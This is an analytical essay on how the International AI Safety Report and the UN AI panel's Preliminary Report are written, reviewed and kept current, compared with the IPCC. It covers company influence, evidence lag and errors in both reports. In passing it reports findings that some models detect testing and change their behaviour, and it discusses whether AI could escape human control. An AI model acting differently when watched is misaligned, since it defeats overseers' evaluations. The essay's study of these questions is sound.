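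They met that deadline with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the work of 75 experts. The first full edition was due by the end of 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025, with 96 contributors. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, and it came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. That took a year, compared with more than four years for the IPCC's 2021 volume, but the second edition is far shorter, with about 150 pages before the references.

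The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues also dropped these from the second edition to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems. Bengio wrote that he had consulted widely first, and that the narrower scope would complement the work of the new UN panel. IPCC authors would have needed governments to agree a new outline before dropping four subjects.

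### Who writes, who advises and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the report in only 33 short paragraphs. Officials took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC, according to Electronic Specifier's *Expertise drives international AI safety report*, but they gave the Chair more power than anyone has in those bodies. The Chair decides the report's scope, who writes it and what it contains, "including wording in the final version".

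For the 2026 edition, Bengio had 33 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Most came from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none listed a major AI developer as an employer. Twenty-four senior advisers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, commented on the draft.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD. Some members are academics, but many are officials. The July 2025 list of people advising Bengio includes the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and, for Japan, a senior executive of Sony. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, and its members are supposed to promote the findings at home. Bengio credited them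 with shaping the interim report's scope and later commenting on the full draft.

When the government announced the panel, Bengio promised that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". In practice, their nominees comment on the report, but Bengio decides what it says. This is similar to government review at the IPCC, except that the IPCC then holds an approval meeting.

The secretariat organises the review, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members for the 2026 edition came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the rest came from Mila, the research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term home. The British government therefore has much closer contact with the drafts than any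 other government, although it agreed when Bengio insisted that the scientists have complete independence.

UK government officials wrote on the web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", and also thanked industry leaders for their valuable input. They presumably meant that no company or government could order a change, which is true under the rules. But officials and companies did comment on the draft, and a review is only useful if it can influence the content.

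### How the review compares with the IPCC's

In 2026 the review had two stages. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections, and then a combined draft went to the panel, the senior advisers, 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The report also acknowledges about 70 people as "informal reviewers".

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve the outline | Chair decides, with the panel's advice |
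| Authors | Scientific leaders choose from nominees | Chair appoints them |
| Outside reviewers | Anyone with relevant expertise can register | No open registration |
| Length of review | Normally at least eight weeks a round | No minimum in the rules |
| Replies to comments | Authors answer every comment in writing | Writers use comments "where appropriate" |
| Check on the replies | Review editors | None |
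| Role of governments | Comment on drafts, then approve the summary line by line | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Last word | Authors on the chapters, governments on the summary | Chair |
| Comments and replies | Public once governments accept the report | Not public |

Some of these omissions probably do little harm, and they save the AI report's authors from having to reply to first-draft comments, a task IPCC authors complained about. Leaving out open registration also saves time, but it gives people the secretariat has not thought of less chance to point out a mistake. After the interim report, Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to send in evidence, though this is not the same as letting them read a draft. Bommasani, who has written for both full editions, links the IPCC's legitimacy to its broad call for nominations, which the AI report's rules do not include.

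Doing without review editors is riskier. The IPCC's review editors failed to prevent the false glacier date, but outsiders could later work out what had happened from the published comments. If a busy writer of the AI report overlooks a reviewer's good objection, probably only the reviewer will know.

Reviewers and authors also overlap. The citation that Bengio and colleagues recommend for the 2026 edition lists senior advisers and panel members as authors, although their main job was to advise and comment. This credits their work but makes them less independent as reviewers. The outside specialists, civil society groups and companies are closer to expert reviewers in the usual sense.

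### How the report records disagreement

Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they can't, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Only one panel member recorded objections in the appendix to the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and worried that readers would conclude that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission and asked for more on how AI affects education and democracy. Neither full edition has a similar section. Members may have had no objections left, or may have preferred not to publish them.

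Seoighe's first point relates to a broader worry that a Chair with strong views and the final say could tilt a report through many small choices of wording without stating anything false. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think such fears are nonsense. Bengio has partly guarded against this risk of bias by recruiting people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that argues against treating AI as a potential superintelligence. The report must also describe disagreements among experts, and the 2026 edition sets out scenarios for AI in 2030 that range from stagnation to rapid acceleration. An IPCC volume has less need of such precautions because no individual controls its wording.

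### Sources without journal peer review

The IPCC's rule that a journal must accept a paper by the cut-off date does not apply to the International AI Safety Report. Under the UK government's published principles, the writers can use sources that have not passed peer review, because the field moves quickly, but they should cite "only high-quality sources". The principles do not define high quality or make anyone responsible for checking it, so the writers have to judge each source themselves and the reviewers have to notice if they judge badly.

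In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Martin School brought together specialists in AI and international relations to discuss scientific assessments. They saw that emphasizing peer-reviewed research would rule out the most current information, which AI companies hold (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

The 2026 edition's section on current capabilities relies heavily on the looser rule. It cites 88 sources, which the table sorts by the form in which the authors cite them. The table groups conference papers with journal articles because the main AI conferences also review papers before accepting them. The last column shows how many sources the authors marked with an asterisk in the reference list, which they use for work published by an AI company or written mostly by company employees.

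| Type of source | Number | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference paper | 28 | 0 |
| Preprint or working paper | 41 | 19 |
| Company report or web page | 13 | 13 |
| Other, such as non-profit reports and news | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 32 |

Just under a third of the sources are journal or conference papers, a little below the share of journal articles in the IPCC's 2001 volume on cutting emissions. The proportion may well differ elsewhere in the 2026 edition, since companies publish more about what their models can do than about topics such as unemployment.

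A strict peer-review requirement would have excluded evidence on both sides of some arguments. Bengio and colleagues cite three preprints for the finding that programmers complete certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants. They contrast this with a self-published study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex work, although the programmers believed it was making them faster.

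### Companies as sources and as reviewers

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report's review to avoid conflicts of interest. In the same document, he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition because they were driving progress in AI and doing much of the research on its risks. In January 2025, he thanked 14 companies for reviewing the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 list has 18 companies, with OpenAI added and Zhipu removed. It includes no major Chinese developer, although the report discusses Chinese models.

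An obvious objection is that companies supply much of the evidence and then comment on how the report interprets it. Anthropic did both on biological weapons, one of the most sensitive subjects in the 2026 edition. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than without one. Earlier studies had found that AI gave little or no help with tasks related to biological weapons, but Bengio and colleagues cite a newer one, from Anthropic's documentation for its own models, in which models without safeguards helped substantially. The report's figures for how well leading models do on two standard tests of academic knowledge also come from developers, OpenAI and Google.

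*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on AI risk whose participants expected any IPCC-like body for AI to face pressure from developers, which have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers of their systems. The participants saw no purely technical way to protect such a body without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation.

However, companies do not always have an interest in reassuring people. A developer may want investors to think its models are powerful, and Anthropic gained no obvious commercial advantage from reporting that its models could help with weapons. Companies can also correct factual mistakes about their own systems that nobody else would notice. Excluding them again would make the review look more impartial but probably leave more errors in the text.

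The report's main protection against company influence is that companies can only comment on the draft, while Bengio and his writers decide what to change. The acknowledgements name the companies that reviewed it. Unlike the IPCC, the report also marks corporate research with asterisks, which is useful to readers who distrust such research.

But the authors seem to have applied the asterisks inconsistently. None of the 28 journal and conference papers in the capabilities section has one, although two articles in *Nature* on medical diagnosis came from teams at Google. Journal review makes a paper more reliable but does not change who paid for the work, and by the authors' definition both articles should be marked. That would bring the total to at least 34 of the 88. Elsewhere in the report, the *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of molecules,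 has no asterisk either.

The report is also less open about its contributors than about the papers it cites. Under its principles, it should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the 2026 edition gives only affiliations for its writers and advisers, and no affiliations for its informal reviewers. Those reviewers include James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. The edition also lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, among the civil society organisations.

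Publishing the companies' comments would help more than any of these labels. Readers can use the IPCC's published files to trace the comment on methane to a coalition's text, but nobody outside the AI report can check whether several companies asked for the same softer wording, or whether they got it. Some companies might be less frank if they knew their comments would become public, and the secretariat might have to remove trade secrets. Publication still seems worthwhile because the reviewers include the firms under assessment.

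### The American decision not to back the 2026 edition

The United States took part in the first full edition, with Saif Khan of the Commerce Department as its nominee. A new president took office just before publication, but the new administration did not leave the panel immediately, and the July 2025 list includes a Commerce Department lawyer. The 2026 edition names 29 of the original 30 countries, all except the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

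US officials gave no public reason for refusing to sign the AI Safety Report, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's questions. Officials may have disliked the findings, but the decision also fits a wider policy. President Trump has told officials to withdraw from several international bodies, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 opposed letting such bodies create frameworks for governing AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The report contains no such framework and recommends no policies, so the administration could have refused to sign it regardless of its contents.

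The refusal did not delay publication, and no rule required Bengio to change the text in response. At the IPCC, a country this determined could have delayed the summary or demanded weaker wording. An expert-led report can lose its most powerful supporter and still appear on time, which matters a good deal for a report intended to come out every year.

However, supporting the report does not commit a government to its findings. Its disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair or of any government that supported it. The 29 countries that stayed have nominated an adviser and agreed to be named, but any of them could dispute a finding without contradicting itself. American support in 2025 meant no more than this. The drop from 30 countries to 29 therefore matters less than it appears to, except that the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers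 and would have to act for many safety measures to work.

Even line-by-line approval might not have kept the United States' support. The country approved the IPCC's 1.5°C summary in 2018 and still refused to welcome the report. Requiring approval would also have let an administration that opposes international AI governance stop the AI report altogether. Bengio's team could still publish government comments, as the IPCC does, so that other countries could see whether American officials had found a scientific fault in the draft or had simply decided not to take part.

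## What the AI Safety Report missed between editions, and its Key Updates

Writing of the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, so the report was nearly eight weeks out of date when it was published on 29 January 2025. Bengio used his two-page Chair's note to cover two later developments, OpenAI's o3 results and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model.

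Bengio thought the o3 results showed the promise of inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power for each problem. This normally makes a model more expensive to use, but R1 showed that researchers were already reducing the cost. Bengio concluded that AI might keep improving as fast as before, or faster, with possible consequences for cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and human control of AI. He acknowledged that he had little evidence, since OpenAI had shared only early test results and nobody outside the company knew how well o3 would handle open-ended work.

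The note picked the right development. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer, that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models to reason through problems in steps. But Bengio did not have time to revise the chapters of the edition, which ran to more than 200 pages, so an official reading the chapter on cyberattacks had to work out alone what o3 might have changed.

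### How old the evidence is when someone reads it

The gap between the cut-off date and publication is only part of the lag. Researchers take time to write up a measurement before any assessment can cite it, and officials may not read a report until months after it appears. Some have to wait for a translation. The UK government added executive summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its web page on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the English text and a week after the Paris summit where governments discussed the report.

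For the newest research in a report, the sum is:

age when read = source's own delay + cut-off to publication + publication to reading

If some ability of AI systems doubles every d months, it has meanwhile grown by this factor:

growth = 2^(age ÷ d)

The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. The table uses both figures and leaves out the sources' own delay.

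| Age of the evidence | Example | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Either full edition on its publication day | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | The 2026 edition, read in December 2026 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 months | The 2025 edition, read just before the next one | 4 times | 11 times |

For a yearly report, publishing more often reduces lag much more than shortening the final stages does. Only about two of the 14 months in the last row came between the cut-off date and publication, and the rest was the wait for the next edition. If each edition had come out on its cut-off date, with no time for final checks, its evidence would still have been 12 months old when the next one appeared. Publishing every six months, with the same two months of preparation, would reduce the maximum age to eight months and the growth in the last column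 from 11 times to four times.

Research can also lag well behind what it describes. In October 2025 the team cited an estimate that AI had written 30% of the Python functions by American open-source programmers in 2024. The research was new, but the programming it described was at least nine months old.

### How reliable the doubling time is

The table illustrates how lag compounds, but it should not be used to forecast AI capabilities, because it assumes steady doubling and depends heavily on the choice of d. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used the seven-month figure to project that AI might complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. It started from tasks of about half an hour, which the best models completed 80% of the time. Reaching sixteen hours, or two working days, would take five doublings, which is almost three years at seven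 months per doubling and less than two years at four.

METR's more recent figures suggest that time horizons are doubling faster than every seven months. Counting only models released since 2024, METR got a doubling time of 89 days, which would mean growth of about 17 times in a year. But the measurements behind that figure are uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a plausible range from just under three hours to just over twelve. It had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and its staff estimated the rest.

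Part of the apparent acceleration also comes from a change in the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the trend also differs slightly.

Soon afterwards METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, though the forecaster did not take the exact number literally. According to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, 12 hours was close to the longest time horizon METR could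 then measure.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

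Four months looks like a reasonable, perhaps slightly cautious, value of d for software tasks that a computer can check. Nobody has a value for tasks that require judgement. There is also a dispute about how well the software figures apply to real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, an official who multiplied last year's findings by eight would badly overestimate what AI does in an ordinary office. Multiplying a risk by eight would make even less sense, because being able to do tasks eight times as long does not make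 a model eight times as dangerous.

### Which findings go out of date

Test scores go out of date fastest. The best models solved about 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in late 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, scores rose from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. Lists of things AI cannot do also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues listed several that they thought most experts agreed on, including carrying out projects lasting several days without help and solving maths problems that need new insight.

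Explanations of why AI is hard to test stay accurate much longer, because the problems come from how people build tests and a better model does not remove them. Developers may have trained a model on the questions in a test, which raises its score without making it more capable. Tests also tend to use problems with clear answers, while people at work often have incomplete information and more than one acceptable solution. The team made both points in October 2025 and again in the 2026 edition, where it called the difference between test results and practical usefulness the "evaluation gap".

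Findings about jobs have also changed little so far, but for a different reason. In October 2025 the team found little effect on total employment but possible losses for young workers in jobs where AI is widely used, and it reached much the same view in February 2026. Economists need a long time to collect such data, so a stable finding could mean that nothing has changed or that nobody has measured the change yet.

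Some conclusions look durable but depend on test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own. This is one of the most reassuring sentences in the edition, but it rests on evidence from before December 2025 about the kind of ability that METR has found growing fastest. An official reading it a year later cannot tell from the report whether it is still true.

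### The two Key Updates

Bengio's team issued two Key Updates in late 2025. Their dates come from the web pages introducing them, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The date of the full edition comes from AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

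| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Subject | Capabilities and what they mean for risks | Safeguards and risk management | All of these |
| Pages before the references | About 20 | 17 | About 150 |
| Writers | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Individual outside commenters thanked | 5 | 3 | About 70 |
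| Civil society groups and companies named as reviewers | None | None | 30 and 18 |
| Stated cut-off | None | None | Research published before December 2025 |

Clare and Prunkl led the writing of all three, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on the Key Updates too. The Key Updates had less outside review. The second, which covers how well companies guard against misuse of their models, lists only three outside experts as commenters.

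The difference may be smaller than the acknowledgements suggest. The Australian department lists four organisations as civil society and industry contributors to both Key Updates, including the Gradient Institute and the company Harmony Intelligence. The 2026 edition names all four as reviewers. Either they commented on the Key Updates without being acknowledged, or the department reused a list from the full edition. Outsiders cannot tell which, because no comments have been published.

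The Key Updates were not much more current than a full edition when they came out. The UK government published the first one in mid-October, and some of its main test scores date from August. That gap of about two months is the same as for both full editions. But readers did not have to wait until February for the next full edition to see these results.

The second update is better understood as an early instalment of the 2026 edition. It came out less than a week before that edition's cut-off, and in it Bengio and his writers mentioned a subject they were saving for the full report. Publishing the update separately gave readers much of the edition's evidence about safeguards ten weeks sooner.

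### Comparing the Key Updates with the 2026 edition

If lighter review had let serious mistakes through, the team would probably have had to correct some of its claims in February. Three of the main claims can be compared directly.

The first concerns task length. In October the team reported that the best time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. In February, after months of further work, its longer and better-reviewed report still gave "just over two hours", close to METR's original estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5. METR had published an estimate of more than five hours for Opus 4.5 five days before the report came out, but that was too late for the December cut-off.

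The edition's presentation could also mislead anyone who had read the October Key Update. Its list of the year's main developments switched to the length of tasks that AI completes reliably, which was about half an hour. Both measures appear later in the edition, but an official who remembered the Key Update's "over two hours" might reasonably have thought that AI had got worse.

The second claim was that some models can detect when people are testing them and change their behaviour. In October the team based this on a few studies, mostly in laboratories, and stressed that nobody knew how much it mattered in ordinary use. By February the team was more confident, and wrote that such behaviour had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore "go undetected before deployment". The claim held up, and if anything the October wording was too cautious.

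The third claim, from November, was that at least 12 companies had Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents describing how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. More than half of the 12 had announced theirs in 2025. The February edition said that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. Both statements can be true if the companies with older frameworks all revised them that year. The Australian department's summary, however, says 12 companies published their own frameworks in 2025, which is wrong according to the Key Update. A mistake like that can spread further than the original wording, because a busy official is more likely to read the summary.

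In one case the Key Update was more precise than the full edition. In October it reported that an AI system had found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws planted on purpose, in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, this became 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The organisers may well have planted the flaws in real programs, but the summary doesn't mention that they were planted, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those programmers left by accident. The change got through even though the full edition had far more outside reviewers than the Key Update.

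None of these comparisons shows that lighter review made the Key Updates less accurate. But they are a weak test, because the same people wrote the Key Updates and the February report and used many of the same sources. Anyone who misread a study in October could easily have misread it again in February. An independent check of the Key Updates against their references would provide much better evidence.

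### Whether more frequent reports help

Bengio's main reason for issuing Key Updates was that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly report. In AAP's press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he also called the first update a "bridge" to the next edition. In their article, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also argued that people quickly get used to new abilities, so that what would have seemed startling a year earlier becomes a footnote in a product announcement. They said policymakers then lose their sense of how fast AI is improving, and that looking back regularly can restore it.

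More reports could make that problem worse. Someone who hears every few weeks that scores have risen a little may notice less than someone who sees a year's change at once. Each report also takes time from officials who have other work and from the panel members who have to comment on drafts. In late 2025 the panel had to deal with two Key Updates and a full edition within a few months. Small ministries have complained about a similar workload at the IPCC.

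Frequent reports may also favour new developments. For the first Key Update, the team chose subjects where "especially significant changes" had occurred. That makes sense for an update, but someone who reads only updates will learn little about what has stayed the same. The newest studies are also the least checked, and the team acknowledged that many of the new studies on biological weapons lacked peer review or independent replication.

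The first Key Update did fairly well at including unexciting findings, many of them discouraging about AI's usefulness. It reported that the best systems completed fewer than 40% of tasks in realistic customer service simulations and 30% of the tasks in a simulated software firm, and that AI had barely affected total employment. It could also have listed the main conclusions of the previous edition that had not changed, so that readers would know which parts they could still rely on.

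Timing seems to be the bigger weakness. In November 2025 Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide" timely updates, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Yet after the 2025 edition, readers waited eight and a half months for the first Key Update and then received three reports in 16 weeks. No third Key Update appears to have been published in the ten months since the 2026 edition. The Australian department's pages, as revised in June 2026, still described the two from 2025 as the first and second "of 2 key updates". The newest evidence in the series is now a year old, long enough on METR's figures for the time horizon to have grown between three and eight times. A Key Update in the summer of 2026 would have been much more useful than one ten weeks before a full edition.

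## The UN AI panel's three-month Preliminary Report

Bengio also co-chaired the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March that year and released their first report, which they called "preliminary", on 1 July. It has 58 pages and 386 references, and covers subjects from chip supply to child safety. The members describe no outside review before publication.

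### What the General Assembly asked for

The panel's mandate comes from resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025. The panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created.

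The four-page resolution contains almost nothing about checking the panel's work. Candidates must commit to take part in "meeting, drafting and reviewing", which seems to mean reviewing one another's drafts. The panel may consult outside experts informally but doesn't have to. The General Assembly set no rules on who should read a draft, which sources count, when to stop adding research or what to do when members disagree.

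Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague text "out of political expediency", Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from June 2026. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on how it was run and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules on review, approval and conflicts of interest. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, an assembly of all member governments decides these rules.

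Governments therefore have no formal way to change the panel's text, and the UN cannot reject its findings. This protects the members from political pressure and saves time, but it also means that nobody outside the panel is required to read a draft.

### How the UN chose the members

Without outside reviewers, the report depends heavily on who the panel's members are. The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The telecommunications agency ITU, the cultural agency UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). About one applicant in 65 was appointed. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and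 Germany.

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it voted on the appointments on 12 February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States requested the vote. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Nine days earlier, the second International AI Safety Report had been published without American support.

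The vote gives the panel a claim to legitimacy that Bengio's other report, the AI Safety Report, lacks because only about 30 countries take part in it. But the panel is more exposed to doubts about industry influence. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, whereas no writer of the 2026 AI Safety Report listed a major AI developer as an employer.

### From the first meeting to publication

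The date of the Secretary-General's list comes from IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the latest data and the June briefing come from the United Nations transcript of the launch.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| General Assembly creates the panel | 26 August 2025 |
| Secretary-General proposes 40 members | 4 February 2026 |
| General Assembly appoints them | 12 February 2026 |
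| First meeting, which elects the co-chairs | 3 March 2026 |
| Latest data in the report | May 2026 |
| Co-chairs meet the General Assembly | 19 June 2026 |
| Publication | 1 July 2026 |
| First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that it worked for three months after its first meeting, holding one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online, or over four a week. Ressa said at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half". The IPCC normally gives outside experts longer than that to review a single draft.

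Three editing and drafting staff at the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies helped the members. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which may give "substantive support" when the panel asks.

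The panel calls its report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so the consultation was to follow publication. Yet the head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the report as "independently verified" in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). He may have meant only that the members were independent of companies and governments, but anyone who thought he meant that outsiders had checked the text would have been misled.

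In June the UN promised to put more information on the panel's website about how outsiders could take part. The panel does not appear to have published any working methods or review rules by early December.

### Mistakes a reviewer might have caught

The executive summary does not always match the report's chapters. In the summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", but in the chapters the tenfold increase is in "data throughput". Collecting data ten times as fast does not necessarily mean finding useful materials ten times as fast.

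The summary also garbles a statistic about jobs. It puts "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 as new since 1945, without naming a country. In the economy chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the jobs are all in the United States.

The main text contains other slips. The panel describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20 or 30 a month to 423, but that is an increase of at least 1,300%. Two of the references on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, which belongs to a single paper, so at least one of them must be wrong.

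None of these errors overturns a main conclusion, and review might not have caught them all, as the 2026 AI Safety Report's mistake about planted software flaws shows. But a fresh reader could find errors like these in an afternoon. Those in the summary matter most, because the UN published it in six languages and the full report only in English and French.

### What "broad consensus" means

In a disclaimer, the panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel doesn't say how many members had to agree, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular sentence or 25 did. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is a stronger claim than the disclaimer supports.

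The IPCC's calibrated confidence language describes how good the evidence is, not how many authors agree. All 40 members of the UN panel might agree that AI could help somebody start a pandemic, but also that the evidence is weak. An IPCC author would attach "low confidence" to such a finding. The panel uses words such as "may" and "likely" without defining them, so readers have to guess what they mean.

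The panel does provide a rough substitute near the end of the report, where it lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons. It also reports conflicting research. One American study found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

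The Preliminary Report describes disagreements among researchers but doesn't show whether the panel's members disagree. The interim AI Safety Report printed Ciarán Seoighe's objections under his name. The UN report contains no equivalent, although it would be surprising if none of the panel's 40 members, who come from 37 countries and include a philosopher and a journalist, had serious objections to anything in its 58 pages.

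Ressa thinks the need for agreement made the report cautious. "You don't drift toward the most alarming claim," she said, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Brysse and colleagues found something similar among climate scientists. Ressa's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the panel can test it without knowing which claims the members dropped.

### The critique from Umeå

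A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stress that they have no evidence that any company or government has captured the panel, but they object that the public has to take its independence on trust. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the whole idea.

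Tucker and colleagues' most convincing complaint is that the panel published no method. It did not explain how it weighed evidence, what counted as consensus or how it handled minority views, even though its mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. They call the result "smoothed". This complaint would hold even if every finding were correct.

They also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk are so prominent when existing harms and inequalities get "much thinner treatment", and they notice that these priorities match the research interests of some of the best-known members. Their criticism seems only half right, since five of the panel's eight headline findings are about unequal access, disinformation, human rights or what countries need in order to benefit from AI. But the panel never explains how it chose what it calls some of the "most pressing" opportunities and risks.

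Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models and then relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are benchmark scores and the doubling time for task length, but the doubling time comes from METR and many of the scores from the research group Epoch AI, neither of which develops frontier models. The panel's page on cybersecurity is a better example. It describes an AI model's discoveries, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its sources for these are Anthropic, which built the model, and the makers of Firefox, who used it. There may not have been better evidence in May, but the panel could have marked company sources, as Bengio's other report does with asterisks.

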